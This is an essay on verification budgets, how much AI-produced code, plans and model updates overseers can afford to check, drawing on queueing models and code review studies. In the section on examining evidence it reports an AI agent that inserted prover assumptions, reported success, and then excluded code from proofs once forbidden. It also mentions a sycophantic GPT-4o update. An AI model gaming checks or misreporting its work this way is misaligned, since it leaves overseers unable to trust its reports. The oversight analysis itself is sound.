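# Verification budgets: which proposed changes an overseer can afford to certify

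## What it means to certify a change, and what the check costs

A verification budget is the time, money or computation available for checking proposed changes in a given period. The idea applies to any organization that reviews work before using it, but it has become pressing because AI systems now produce code, plans and new versions of AI models much faster than people can check them. Someone still has to decide what to accept, and checking everything carefully can take far more than the budget allows.

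Jarred Sumner faced such a decision in May 2026. Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser, and had spent 11 days supervising up to 64 parallel copies of Anthropic's model Claude as they translated Bun from the programming language Zig into another, Rust. The result was one pull request (a packaged code change submitted for review before it joins the main code) that added 1,009,272 lines. As Sumner recounts in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), the decision to accept it rested on Bun's existing test suite, which makes over a million individual comparisons, on further copies of Claude with instructions to look for faults, and on Sumner's own reading of part of the code. Sumner merged the change once every test passed on all six platforms. The team has since found and fixed 19 regressions, meaning things that worked in the old version and broke in the new one.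 (Anthropic owns Bun, and Sumner works there.)

The translation was a *change*, meaning a proposed code edit, plan or model update that takes effect only if someone accepts it. Claude was the *proposer*, the person or AI system that produces the change, and Sumner was the *overseer*, the person, team or institution that decides whether to accept it. An overseer checks a change against a *specification*, which states what the change must and must not do. Here the specification was roughly "behave as the old Bun did", and the test suite stood in for it. A *certificate* is evidence attached to a change that the overseer can check, such as a proof or, in this case, a passing test run. To *certify* a change is to accept it based on a check that meets a stated standard.

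A certified change can still be defective, and accepting one that is defective is called a *false acceptance*. Strictly speaking, the Bun merge was a false acceptance, though the label is harsh for a change of that size, since the new version also fixes 128 bugs in the old one. Refusing a sound change is a *false rejection*. Overseers notice this error less often because a refused change never runs, so nobody learns that it would have worked.

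Both definitions assume that someone can tell which changes are defective, which is hard even for small changes. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) collected 90 AI-written fixes for Django, a web framework. An especially strict set of tests initially labelled 60 of them wrong and 30 correct. After closer inspection, the paper changed eight labels from wrong to correct. Seven of these fixes had each failed a test that required a detail the bug report never asked for, such as the name of a helper function, and the eighth had failed a broken test. The paper also changed three labels from correct to wrong after finding an input that the official fix handled, the AI's fix did not, and no test used.

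### Checking an answer and finding one

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives the example of sudoku, where solving the puzzle means trying many candidates but checking a completed grid takes one pass over its rows, columns and boxes. Cook's *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* gives the example of factoring. No publicly known method can recover two 1,000-digit primes from their product in any practical time, but anyone who has the primes can multiply them and confirm the answer in a split second.

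People picked these problems because their answers are easy to check, so they don't show that checking is generally the easy part. Wei also lists tasks that are hard to check. Following someone else's data-processing program closely enough to be sure it works can take as long as writing it. Anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years.

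Cook also notes that producing a solution is enough to show that one exists, while showing that none exists requires somehow covering every possibility. An overseer checking a code change mostly faces the second task, because they need to know that no input makes the change do harm. Showing that the change does contain a bug is much easier, because someone can run the offending input and watch what happens.

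Wei counts a website like Instagram as easy to verify because any layperson can quickly see whether it works. That seems right only if the specification covers little beyond what users can see. A layperson can see that the photos load, but not that the site keeps private messages private. Unlike a sudoku, which can be completely specified in a few lines, most changes have no complete specification.

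*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes AI agents writing security software in SPARK, a programming language designed so that an automatic prover can check the code. In the part that handled SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, the agent swapped two fields in the formula for deriving encryption keys. The code still passed every proof, because nobody had written down the order of the fields as a property to prove. It also completed the opening handshake with OpenSSH, a widely used independent implementation, but failed on the first encrypted packet.

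Model updates have the same weakness. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had done well in standard evaluations and in a small user trial. OpenAI's published principles for model behavior already discouraged sycophancy, but none of the pre-release evaluations measured it.

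Plans are harder to certify because what matters is their outcome in the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a proposal for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, considers the rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts outside the conversation, so a formal check would need a detailed model of the world. It would also need a definition of harm, and people disagree about the borderline cases. An overseer can substitute something easier to measure, but a system that optimizes hard for the substitute may satisfy it and still do harm.

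Even with a good specification, the harm may appear only in rare conditions. In March 2026 Anthropic changed its coding tool Claude Code so that a session left idle for over an hour would drop the model's older reasoning once, when the user came back. A bug made it drop the reasoning on every later turn as well, so the model kept losing the reasons for its earlier actions. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the change had passed several human and automated code reviews, two levels of tests, automated verification and use by the company's own staff. Finding the cause took more than a week. Rare faults can survive years of intensive use, as did an error in LEDA, a library of algorithms, that Neumann, Schmidt and Rizkallah mention in *How to Trust the Output of Your Program*.

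The checker must also understand the change, and the length of a change is a poor guide to how much work that takes. The Claude Code bug came from the interaction of three systems. When Anthropic later ran its automated reviewer on the faulty change, Opus 4.7 found the bug if it also had the surrounding code from the other repositories, but the older Opus 4.6 did not find it.

### Rice's theorem

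Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that no tool can take any program and any specification and report, without error, whether the program meets the specification. His theorem concerns what programs do when they run, not how their text looks. If some programs have a property of this kind and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

The argument builds on Alan Turing's earlier result that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. Suppose an algorithm could perfectly detect programs that square numbers. For any program *A* and input *i*, we could write a new program *t* that, given a number *n*, first runs *A* on *i*, ignores the result, and then returns *n*². If *A* stops on *i*, then *t* squares numbers. If *A* runs forever, *t* never returns anything. Applying the detector to *t* would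 therefore decide whether *A* stops on *i*, which Turing showed no algorithm can always do. The same construction works for other properties of behavior.

The theorem is about all programs at once, and this leaves an overseer a good deal of room:

- People and machines can still prove things about a particular program.
- An overseer can refuse any program that arrives without a proof, or accept only programs in a restricted form that makes checking possible. Type systems, which many programming languages use to exclude certain errors, work this way.
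- A tool can err in one direction only, never accepting a defective program but refusing some sound ones. This trades false acceptances for false rejections.
- Programs with a finite number of possible states fall outside the theorem, though checking them may still take too long.

An overseer who cannot tell what a program does can also send it back and ask for a plainer one. When the proposer is cooperative, this makes the theorem much less of a problem in practice. It helps less when the proposer is trying to get a defect past the check, since a program can look plain without being plain. The theorem does not explain the SSH and sycophancy failures. Both checks left out the property that mattered, so even a flawless checker working from the same list would have missed the problem.

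### Three costs in every check

A check involves writing a specification, producing evidence and examining it. One specification can serve many changes. If writing it takes effort *S* and it serves *n* changes, each of which takes effort *E* to produce evidence and *X* to examine it, the average effort per check is *S*/*n* + *E* + *X*. Sumner was in an unusually good position because Bun's tests already existed and, since they were written in TypeScript, worked on both the Zig and Rust versions.

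Writing a specification by hand can be very slow. *SpecAgent* (2026) cites a project on X509-parser, a C program that reads security certificates, in which specification and proof together took five calendar months. SpecAgent's automated method cost about 62 cents in model calls on average, but on benchmark tasks rather than a comparable project. However, *From Natural Language to Verified C* (2026) warns that generated code may pass verification only because the generated specification is too weak to capture what the user wanted, and *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026), which tested models on 400 problems in four programming languages, found specification quality to be a bottleneck. Models also seem to be worse at writing specifications than at writing code. Stricter tests in *VeriScale* (2026) lowered GPT-5.5's score for writing code by about 11% and its score for writing specifications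 by about 24%. Part of the human work therefore remains, but *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes it shifting from writing down what one wants to checking that the written version is accurate.

**Producing the evidence.** Proofs have traditionally been expensive to produce. The verification burden, as the term is used here, is the cost of proving a program correct divided by the cost of writing it. AI agents have lowered the cost of proof in at least some settings. Philipp compares two implementations of FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme, each with a proof that it is free of run-time errors such as out-of-bounds memory access. A junior developer needed about six weeks, and the AI agents needed about six hours of human supervision. Philipp estimates a 20- to 40-fold saving but calls this single comparison illustrative only. Even when proof is cheaper, code may still go unverified.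 De Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, points to a 100,000-line C compiler that Anthropic's agents built in two weeks for under $20,000, and observes that no one was formally verifying the result.

**Examining the evidence.** A machine can easily check a finished formal proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* notes that a few hundred lines of human-written code can do this, so the overseer needs to understand only that code, not the proof. The overseer must still find out what the proof covers. When one of Philipp's agents could not prove certain facts, it inserted commands telling the prover to assume them, and reported success. A human reviewer caught this and forbade it, and the agent then began excluding pieces of code from the proof. Philipp could not ban all exclusions, because some are legitimate. When the evidence is an expert's reading, producing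 it and examining it are nearly the same act, and the work falls on human reviewers, who are in short supply.

Methods for stretching a verification budget differ mainly in which parts of this work they reduce and who does it. For example, requiring proposers to attach proofs means that they, rather than the overseer, must produce the evidence. Random audits reduce the number of checks, though each check takes as much work as before.

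### Grades of assurance

| Grade | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | The change meets the specification on every input, under stated assumptions | Whether the specification is right, and whether the assumptions hold |
| Bounded check | No violation exists within a stated limit, such as a number of steps | Everything beyond the limit |
| Test | The change gave the expected result on particular inputs | All other inputs |
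| Expert reading | A qualified person read the change and found no reason to refuse it | Whatever the reader missed or did not know to look for |
| Spot check | A sample of the change, or of its behavior, looked sound | The rest |

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* offers a finer scale for automated checks, from level 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to level 10 (a proof short enough for people to read). Ad hoc tests are at level 1. Strong guarantees begin at level 8, where the checker can calculate how much of the system's range of states it has not yet covered.

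Scales like this rank checks by how firmly they establish a property, not by how many kinds of fault they catch, and a check with a weaker grade often catches faults that a stronger one misses. An early version of Philipp's FrodoKEM code packed two bits of the message into each coefficient, which is correct for the smallest version of the scheme but wrong for the larger ones. The code passed every proof and the tests for the smallest version, and only the tests for the larger versions exposed the fault.

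Expert review can also catch faults that tests miss, but reviewers' judgments are noisy. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation group METR asked four open-source maintainers to review fixes that AI agents from 2024 and 2025 had written and that had passed a benchmark's automated tests. After an adjustment for inconsistency in their judgments, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half. Some of their objections were to style, but others were that the fix did not work or broke other code. The adjustment was needed because the same maintainers, who did not know who had written each fix, also rejected 32% of human-written fixes that their projects had merged years before. They were working without their usual automated tools, so that figure may overstate how often they reject sound changes in practice.

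Spot checks are the least systematic grade of check, but in the sycophancy case they came closest to catching the problem. Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. The company weighed this against good evaluation results and positive signals from trial users, and released the update.

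## Which changes a fixed budget leaves uncertified

Suppose an AI system proposes 100 changes a day, each of which takes 45 minutes to check properly, and the organization's reviewers have 600 minutes a day between them. Checking every change would take 4,500 minutes. The reviewers can certify about 13 a day, leaving the other 87 uncertified.

They could instead spend six minutes on each of the 100, but then no change would get the check that the standard requires. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a paper on keeping human reviewers' workload within their capacity, cites some evidence from patent offices of what happens when reviewers hurry. After promotions reduced the time examiners had for each application, they searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less valid on average.

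### Block, queue or accept

An overseer who keeps to the 45-minute standard can block the other 87 changes. Nothing unchecked then takes effect, but if nine in ten changes are sound, the overseer wrongly rejects about 78 a day, some of which may be repairs that the current system needs. Institutions sometimes choose this approach. In 2025 the computer science section of arXiv, a repository for research papers, stopped accepting review articles and position papers that had not already passed peer review. According to Naito, it cited a surge in submissions that it attributed largely to AI-assisted writing.

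If the overseer queues the 87 changes, the backlog grows by about that many each day. After ten days it holds roughly 867 changes, or 65 days of checking. A change that arrives then will wait 65 working days, and by that time the surrounding code may have changed so much that someone has to rewrite the proposed change. Queueing can absorb a temporary surge, but when the excess is permanent, it is close to blocking, except that proposers find out later.

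The last option is to accept the 87 unchecked. Murray writes in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs* that code often ships unchecked when there is too much to audit, but gives no figures. If one change in ten is defective, about nine defects get through each day, and some of them will come back as work for the same reviewers. Suppose they all do, and each takes an hour to repair. The repairs take about 520 of the next day's 600 minutes, leaving time for one or two checks, so even more defects get through. Within a few days repairs use up the whole budget and checking stops. If each repair took half an hour instead, the reviewers could keep up about seven checks a day.

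### Delay near full capacity

An overseer who keeps arrivals below capacity can still face long delays. The simplest standard model of a queue, M/M/1, has a single reviewer, changes that arrive at random moments, and checking times that vary randomly around an average. MIT OpenCourseWare's *M/M/1 Queue* shows that if the reviewer can check *μ* changes a day and *λ* arrive, a change spends an average of 1/(*μ* − *λ*) days waiting and under review. This equals the average checking time divided by the share of capacity that is spare. At 80% load, a fifth of capacity is spare, so a change takes 5 times the average checking time, on average. At 95% load, it takes 20 times.

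If the 600 minutes are one reviewer's day, an 80% load is about 10.7 changes a day, and the average change is through in under four hours. A 95% load is about 12.7 changes a day, and the average change takes 15 hours, or one and a half working days. Two extra changes a day quadruple the delay because work arrives in bunches. The reviewer can't use an idle morning to review five changes that arrive together that afternoon, and only spare capacity can clear the resulting backlog.

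Arrivals can also jump. Naito reports that the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's total, and that trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. A jump of that size would overload even an office running at 40% of capacity.

Uneven checking times make waits longer. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, compare a team that does each task by hand with a team that checks AI drafts and later repairs whatever it missed. In their worked example, the manual tasks average one hour and vary little. The AI-assisted tasks average 0.85 hours, but a few need long repairs. When fewer than about 0.76 tasks arrive per hour, the AI-assisted team has the longer queue, even though it has less work to do. Above that rate, the manual team has the longer queue because it is so close to capacity that the time saved by using AI matters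 more than the unevenness.

Congestion also changes what reviewers choose to read. In the same model, each reviewer roughly estimates a draft's chance of containing an error and reads it only if that chance exceeds a threshold. The threshold equals the value of a reviewer's time divided by the product of review's effectiveness and the loss from an escaped error. A longer queue raises the value of that time because every minute spent on one draft delays all the others. When Bartolucci and Vivo made risky drafts more common in one illustrative run, the threshold rose from about 11% to 33%. Reviewers then passed drafts unread even when they thought there was a 30% chance of an error. They did this to minimize the total loss from errors and delay, not because they were lazy or trusted the drafts too much. No one has fitted these numbers to a real team.

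### Why cheaper generation soon stops helping

In the example so far, generating changes has cost the reviewers nothing. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) uses a single budget for both generating and checking. It models an AI system that generates candidates, such as proofs or molecules, checks them, and retrains on those that pass. If the system checks every candidate, a budget *B* covers at most *B*/(*g* + *v*) of them, rounded down, where *g* is the cost of generating a candidate and *v* the average cost of checking one.

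With a budget of 600 minutes for generating and checking candidates, and 45 minutes per check, an overseer can cover only one candidate if generating it takes eight hours. Cutting generation to 45 minutes per candidate raises the number to 6, and cutting it to 5 minutes raises it to 12. Cutting it to zero adds only one more. Any further increase requires a larger budget or shorter checks.

The limit applies only to candidates that the system checks. A system could generate thousands of candidates, rank them, and check only the most promising. Easy generation would still help, because the candidates that reach the checker would be better. How much better depends on the quality of the ranking, and Avestimehr and colleagues note that without a model of the ranking, there is no general formula for dividing the budget.

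Their model also gives a reason why checks may take more resources over time. Suppose half of all candidates are invalid, and the checker accepts every valid candidate but also 1% of the invalid ones. When 10% of candidates are both valid and new, about one in 21 additions to the system's stock of results is wrong. Later, most valid candidates repeat earlier finds. Once only 0.5% of candidates are both valid and new, half of the additions are wrong, even though the checker hasn't changed. Keeping the stock as accurate as before requires a stricter check, and if stricter checks take more resources, the same budget covers fewer of them.

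### Tasks that are cheap to automate and costly to verify

Real changes take varying amounts of time to check, not a uniform 45 minutes. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models an economy in which each task has its own cost to automate and its own cost to verify. The cost to automate falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost to verify is the checker's wage times the feedback delay, divided by the checker's experience.

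The feedback delay is the time it takes to find out whether the work was good. It is milliseconds for a compiler error and can be years for a venture capital investment. A long delay makes verification expensive even if reading the work takes only an hour, because whoever signs off remains responsible for the outcome. More experienced checkers work faster but charge more. If a checker with twice the experience charges more than twice as much, hiring them makes verification more expensive.

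A task is cheap enough to automate if the machine costs less than a worker's wage. It is cheap enough to verify if checking it costs less than the most anyone will pay for the check. Catalini and colleagues call this maximum the verification budget, which applies to each task separately, not to a day's total. These two conditions divide tasks into four zones. The numbers below describe an imaginary economy of 100 tasks.

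| | Affordable to verify | Too costly to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone: 20 tasks | Runaway Risk Zone: 20 tasks |
| **Costly to automate** | Human Artisan Zone: 40 tasks | Pure Tacit Zone: 20 tasks |

The Runaway Risk Zone is the dangerous one because a firm that automates these tasks saves money immediately, while much of the harm from unchecked work may come later and affect other people.

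The model's main measure is the *measurability gap*, the share of tasks that are cheap to automate minus the share that are affordable to verify. In the imaginary economy it is 40% minus 60%, or −20%. Although the gap is negative, 20 tasks are still in the danger zone. The Safe Industrial Zone counts toward both shares and cancels out, so the gap equals the danger zone's share minus the artisan zone's. A large artisan zone, made up of tasks that people can check but machines can't yet do cheaply, will therefore hide the danger.

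Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the gap can be negative and that the danger zone drives the risk. However, their equation for how AI systems drift away from human intentions uses the gap and treats a negative gap as zero. Applied to the imaginary economy, it would show no drift, even with all 20 tasks in the danger zone running unchecked. The gap becomes a good measure only when AI can do almost everything cheaply, because the artisan zone is then nearly empty. Until then, an overseer would do better to count the tasks in the danger zone.

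The formula for verification cost also omits the size of a change and its connections to other parts of the system. Taken literally, it gives a low value even for a million-line change, as long as any fault shows up at once.

### Whether human verification stays scarce

The model's gloomier predictions depend on human verification staying scarce while AI gets cheaper. Catalini and colleagues give two reasons to expect this. People learn to check work by doing routine versions of it, which AI is taking over. And when experts correct an AI system, their corrections become training data that helps automate their own jobs. They support the first reason with a 16% relative fall in employment among people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. Fewer juniors now may well mean fewer experts later, but the figure does not measure people's ability to check work.

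In the short run, review capacity is scarce for the simpler reason that people can read only so much in a day. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) likewise notes that this capacity does not grow just because AI agents can produce more patches. It also warns that nearly all its evidence on human oversight predates agents that work alone for long periods.

Naito shows that the argument holds however much spare capacity reviewers start with. If their load grows by a fixed percentage each year while capacity grows by a fixed amount, load eventually exceeds capacity. If load grows 30% a year and capacity is otherwise constant, doubling the number of reviewers delays that point by 2.6 years, and permanently removing 95% of the load delays it by 11.4 years. The result no longer holds if capacity grows by at least the same percentage as load.

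Hiring probably can't keep that up for long, but machine checking might. Naito limits the argument to fields where no mechanical check can establish that work is correct, which leaves out much software. Running Bun's existing tests on another change, for example, takes almost no human time.

AI reviewers might extend this to properties that no test covers. Catalini and colleagues include such reviewers in their model, at a cost that falls as computing power grows, but add a penalty because a checker built like the proposer is likely to miss the same faults. They assume that this penalty is large without measuring it, and much of their pessimism depends on that assumption. It therefore seems safe to assume that careful human reading is scarce, but not that checking is scarce when machines can do it. For work that needs judgment, whether checking is scarce depends on how often AI reviewers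 miss the same faults as the proposer.

Bartolucci and Vivo show that AI assistance can rescue an overloaded team only if it brings the total demand for human attention, including later repairs, below the team's capacity. A team with 600 minutes a day for 100 changes must therefore average less than six minutes per change. A tool that cut each check from 45 minutes to 15 would triple the number of certified changes to 40 a day, but the backlog would still grow by 60 changes a day.

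### Which changes drop out first

These models suggest which changes will go uncertified first. This is a prediction, which records of real reviews can test.

Suppose the changes still need 4,500 minutes in total, but 60 small ones need 10 minutes each, 30 medium ones need 60, and 10 large ones need 210. Reviewers who pick changes at random still certify about 13 a day. Reviewers who always pick the quickest certify all 60 small changes and never reach the others. An organization that counts certified changes would see its count more than quadruple, but the unchecked changes would still need 3,900 minutes of review.

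This habit disadvantages large changes most, particularly if the resources needed for checking grow faster than a change's length. Avestimehr and colleagues allow for this by making those resources proportional to length raised to some power of at least 1. If the power were 1.5, a change ten times as long would take about 32 times the resources to check. They present this as a simplified formula, not a measurement.

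Novel changes are expensive for a different reason: each has to bear the whole cost of its own specification.

To check an entangled change, the reviewer has to understand other parts of the system too. The Claude Code fault, for example, arose from three systems interacting. Changes can also interact with each other, so checking each one alone may miss a fault that only a pair produces, and 100 changes form 4,950 pairs. If the overseer accepts 87 unchecked changes alongside 13 certified ones, the certificates may soon become invalid, because the unchecked changes may have altered the certified code.

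The fourth kind is changes whose harm appears slowly. A reviewer can't observe a failure that happens next year in a 45-minute check, so the overseer must either wait or rely on an early sign that may be misleading.

The prediction is weaker if overseers choose by risk rather than speed. The reviewers in Bartolucci and Vivo's model look most closely at the drafts that seem most dangerous and let through those that seem safe. Catalini and colleagues likewise expect firms to pay for expert checks where failure is costly to the firm itself, as in healthcare and finance. A large and alarming change might then get its three and a half hours while 21 small ones go through unread. Whether that is a good use of the time depends on how much harm each minute of checking prevents, which rules for choosing what to check are meant to estimate. Changes that are slow to show harm are likely to go unchecked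 either way, since they take a long time to check and tend to look safe when the overseer has to decide.

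## How much human code review can cover

In code review, someone reads a proposed change before it is added to the main code. Software teams rely on it to catch much of what their automated tests miss. It is also a good place to study the effects of overload, because code-hosting platforms such as GitHub record who reviewed each proposed change (called a pull request), when, and what they wrote.

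### What a reviewer does, and why

A review starts when a developer or an AI agent opens a pull request. The platform shows the old and new code side by side, usually with automated test results. The reviewer reads the changes, comments on particular lines, and then approves the pull request, asks for revisions or leaves only the comments. After any revisions, someone with permission merges the change into the main code or closes the request. Many projects don't enforce these steps, so a person with permission can merge a change that nobody else has read.

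*Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) reports that only about one in seven of a sample of review comments at Microsoft concerned a defect, although most programmers and managers there said the purpose of review was to catch defects. More of the comments suggested improvements to code that already worked. Review also teaches people about parts of the system they did not write, and it gives the team somebody besides the author who can answer for the change.

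These other purposes are harder to serve when an AI agent wrote the code. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) analyzes blog posts and forum threads where developers discuss code review. Developers often complain that no human formed the intention behind AI-written code, so the reviewer has to reconstruct it. They also report that the code looks polished, which tempts them to skim. These posts are evidence of what developers believe, and AI may have written some of them, but the complaints give a reason to expect that a line of AI-written code takes longer to review properly than a line from a colleague.

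### How fast people can read code

The best-known figures on reading speed come from a study at Cisco by SmartBear, a company that sells code review software. The study, which Jason Cohen described in *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review* (2006), covered about 2,500 reviews of 3.2 million lines of code. Reviewers who read faster than about 450 lines an hour usually recorded fewer defects per thousand lines than average. They also recorded fewer per thousand lines as changes grew larger. SmartBear advised reviewing at most 200 to 400 lines at a time, at no more than 500 lines an hour.

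Reviewers with a combined 600 minutes a day can read 4,000 lines a day at 400 lines an hour. At that rate, they would need about 252 working days to read the pull request that translated Bun into Rust.

The evidence for these rates is weak. Nobody knew how many defects the Cisco changes contained, so a fast reviewer who recorded few may have missed some or may have been reading simple code. The result for large changes is also ambiguous. If a reviewer finds three defects in a 100-line change and six in a 400-line change, the number per thousand lines falls from 30 to 15, perhaps because the reviewer got tired or because the longer change contained more routine code. SmartBear also had a product to sell, and it studied a single group of developers at one company.

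Later case studies did not produce a better estimate than 400 lines an hour. *Modern Code Review: A Case Study at Google* (Sadowski et al., 2018) examined nine million reviewed changes. The median change was 24 lines long, and developers spent about three hours a week reviewing. These figures show how small Google kept its reviews, but they don't measure how much code a person can review well. *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews* (Bosu, Greiler and Bird, 2015) found that at Microsoft, the more files a change touched, the smaller the share of review comments that were useful to its author. Large changes therefore probably get worse reviews, but 400 lines an hour is only a rule of thumb, and all of this work predates AI agents that write whole pull requests.

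### What happened when firms adopted coding agents

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, measured how AI coding tools affected each stage of software production. Their data, which include code, task lists and calendars, come from Jellyfish, whose software tracks the activity of engineering teams. Because firms adopted the tools at different times, Chen and Stratton could compare adopters with firms that had not yet adopted them or never did. This comparison isolates the effect of the tools only if both groups would have changed in similar ways without them. Chen and Stratton argue that this is plausible because the date of adoption depends partly on how long a firm's security checks, legal approval and small trials take.

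Their August 2026 version covered 718 firms up to March 2026. A November version covers 655 firms and 720,542 engineers up to August 2026. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reports its results for firms that adopted coding agents:

| Measure | Change after adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
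| Wait for a reviewer | +59.9% |
| Time in active review | +58.5% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Labor spent on coding | −22.7% |
| Labor spent on review | +43.4% |
| Finished tasks | +13.7% (borderline significant) |
| Bug reports per developer | No significant change |

Woodruff had argued days earlier that most teams respond to large amounts of AI-written code by approving it without reading it properly. After seeing these results, Woodruff withdrew that claim and concluded that the typical firm responds by "reading harder".

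The labor figures support only part of that conclusion. If they are comparable with the output figures, review labor per pull request rose by about 6%, and review labor per line of code hardly changed. Reviewers kept up with the extra volume but don't seem to have spent much more effort on each change, so most of the added delay was probably time spent waiting for a reviewer to start or for the author to revise. This fits the queueing models, in which a moderate increase in work can cause a much larger increase in delay. The extra comments may mean that reviewers were more careful or that there was more to object to in the code. Chen and Stratton did find that a larger share of changes needed revision.

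The result for bug reports is encouraging, since firms were producing more code and finishing somewhat more tasks. But the lack of a statistically significant change does not rule out a modest rise in bugs, and bug reports record only the faults that someone noticed and wrote down. Woodruff points out that the study has no data on outages, and that firms that pay to track their engineering may be more disciplined than most. One engineer whom Chen and Stratton interviewed described outages caused by AI-written code, after which the company began to require senior approval for such code.

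The estimates are also still changing. In the August estimates, agents increased the number of pull requests by 23%, and Chen and Stratton could rule out an increase in finished tasks of more than 12%. The November estimate for finished tasks is above 12%. The agents may have improved during the added months, or the higher estimate may be due to the change in the sample.

### More code, and somewhat more software

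In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found a much wider gap between writing code and finishing it. They combined public GitHub records of more than 100,000 developers with Microsoft's data on who used which AI tools. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, when fewer people had access to such tools.

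Agents that work alongside a developer, such as Claude Code, increased lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65%, and releases (versions packaged for users) by only 20%. Older tools that suggest code as the developer types increased lines of code by 228% and releases by 10%.

Most of the gap between 741% and 20% arises before review begins. Lines of code grew by 741%, while pull requests grew by 65%. Some of the code may never have reached a pull request, and pull requests may have become longer. Review can explain only the later drop from 65% to 20%, and testing, polishing and deciding what to release also happen at that stage. Longer pull requests would still add to reviewers' work, even if their number grew slowly.

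Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for the human work that follows it. A simplified version with one stage and equal weights shows how strong this effect is. If *X* is the amount of code and *H* the amount of human effort, both starting at 1, output is

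*Y* = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%. Unlimited code raises it by only 26%. Doubling both doubles output.

The equal weights are chosen here for illustration, and different weights would change the numbers. They would not remove the ceiling, because with an elasticity this low, any fixed amount of human effort eventually limits output. The study does not show how much of that effort is review. It also leaves out software that companies build for their own use, and it measures quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps grew but their total use in the first three months did not. Some of the code that was never released may not have been worth releasing.

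### Which changes nobody reviews

Reviewers can also keep up by letting some changes through unread. Estimates of how often they do this with AI-written code depend heavily on which projects are studied and what counts as a review.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars, a rough sign of popularity. About 61% had no recorded review. In projects where the data also include pull requests by humans, the figure for agents was 29%, slightly below the 35% for humans in those projects.

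The reviewer was often another AI system. Only about 16% of the agents' pull requests in the full sample had a human reviewer. In projects with both agent and human authors, the share was about 30% for agents' pull requests and 31% for humans'. About a quarter of the human reviewers' comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as a command to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% of their comments on humans' pull requests. The remaining comments included thanks and one-word approvals as well as real criticism.

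Duma and colleagues count all pull requests, merged or not. An unreviewed change that nobody merges wastes some effort but can't break the software, so the share of merged changes that no human reviewed matters more to an overseer.

Agarwal and colleagues measured that share in 2,860 GitHub projects with pull requests from both agents and humans. For agents' changes, it fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12% in February 2026, slightly below the steady human rate of about 14%. Project teams seem to have merged agents' work freely at first and then begun to treat it more like human work. Alternatively, more careful teams may have started using agents later, which would lower the overall rate even if no team changed its habits.

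These percentages pool all the pull requests, so busy projects count most. When Agarwal and colleagues instead gave each project equal weight and averaged over the whole period, the unreviewed shares were 34.5% for agents and 30.5% for humans. They also recorded which people took part in each review:

| People taking part | Agents' changes | Humans' changes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
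| Only the author, or the person who ran the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

The conclusion depends on how one reads the second row. If the agent is the author, the person who ran it is an independent reviewer, and about 66% of agents' changes had an independent review, compared with 48% of humans' changes. If the agent is only a tool, that person was reviewing their own work, and the figure for agents drops to about 25%.

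The stricter count seems better for a verification budget. Someone who asked for a change already has an idea of what it should do, and is likely to overlook the same things when reading the result as when writing the request. They may also want the task finished. But they did not write the code, so their review is more useful than an author's second look at their own work. Neither count includes reading that GitHub did not record, such as a developer checking an agent's code on their own computer before opening the pull request.

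How often agents' changes go unreviewed depends on the type of change. Among projects that merge some changes without review, Agarwal and colleagues found that 69% of agents' changes to tests went unreviewed, compared with 41% of their refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does) and 25% of their bug fixes. For human authors, the rates ranged only from 8% to 14%. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that teams choose which of the agents' changes to review by how risky they seem.

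If so, tests are a questionable place to save review effort. A faulty test doesn't harm users directly, but teams use tests to decide whether to accept other changes. If an agent writes a test too weak to catch its own mistakes, a later defect can appear certified. Refactoring errors can also be hard to see, because refactoring is supposed to have no visible effect.

This breakdown supports the idea that overseers choose which changes to review partly by apparent risk, not only by speed. It doesn't show whether large, novel or entangled changes go unreviewed more often, because it sorts changes by purpose rather than by how much work they take to check.

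### Whether reviewers become less careful

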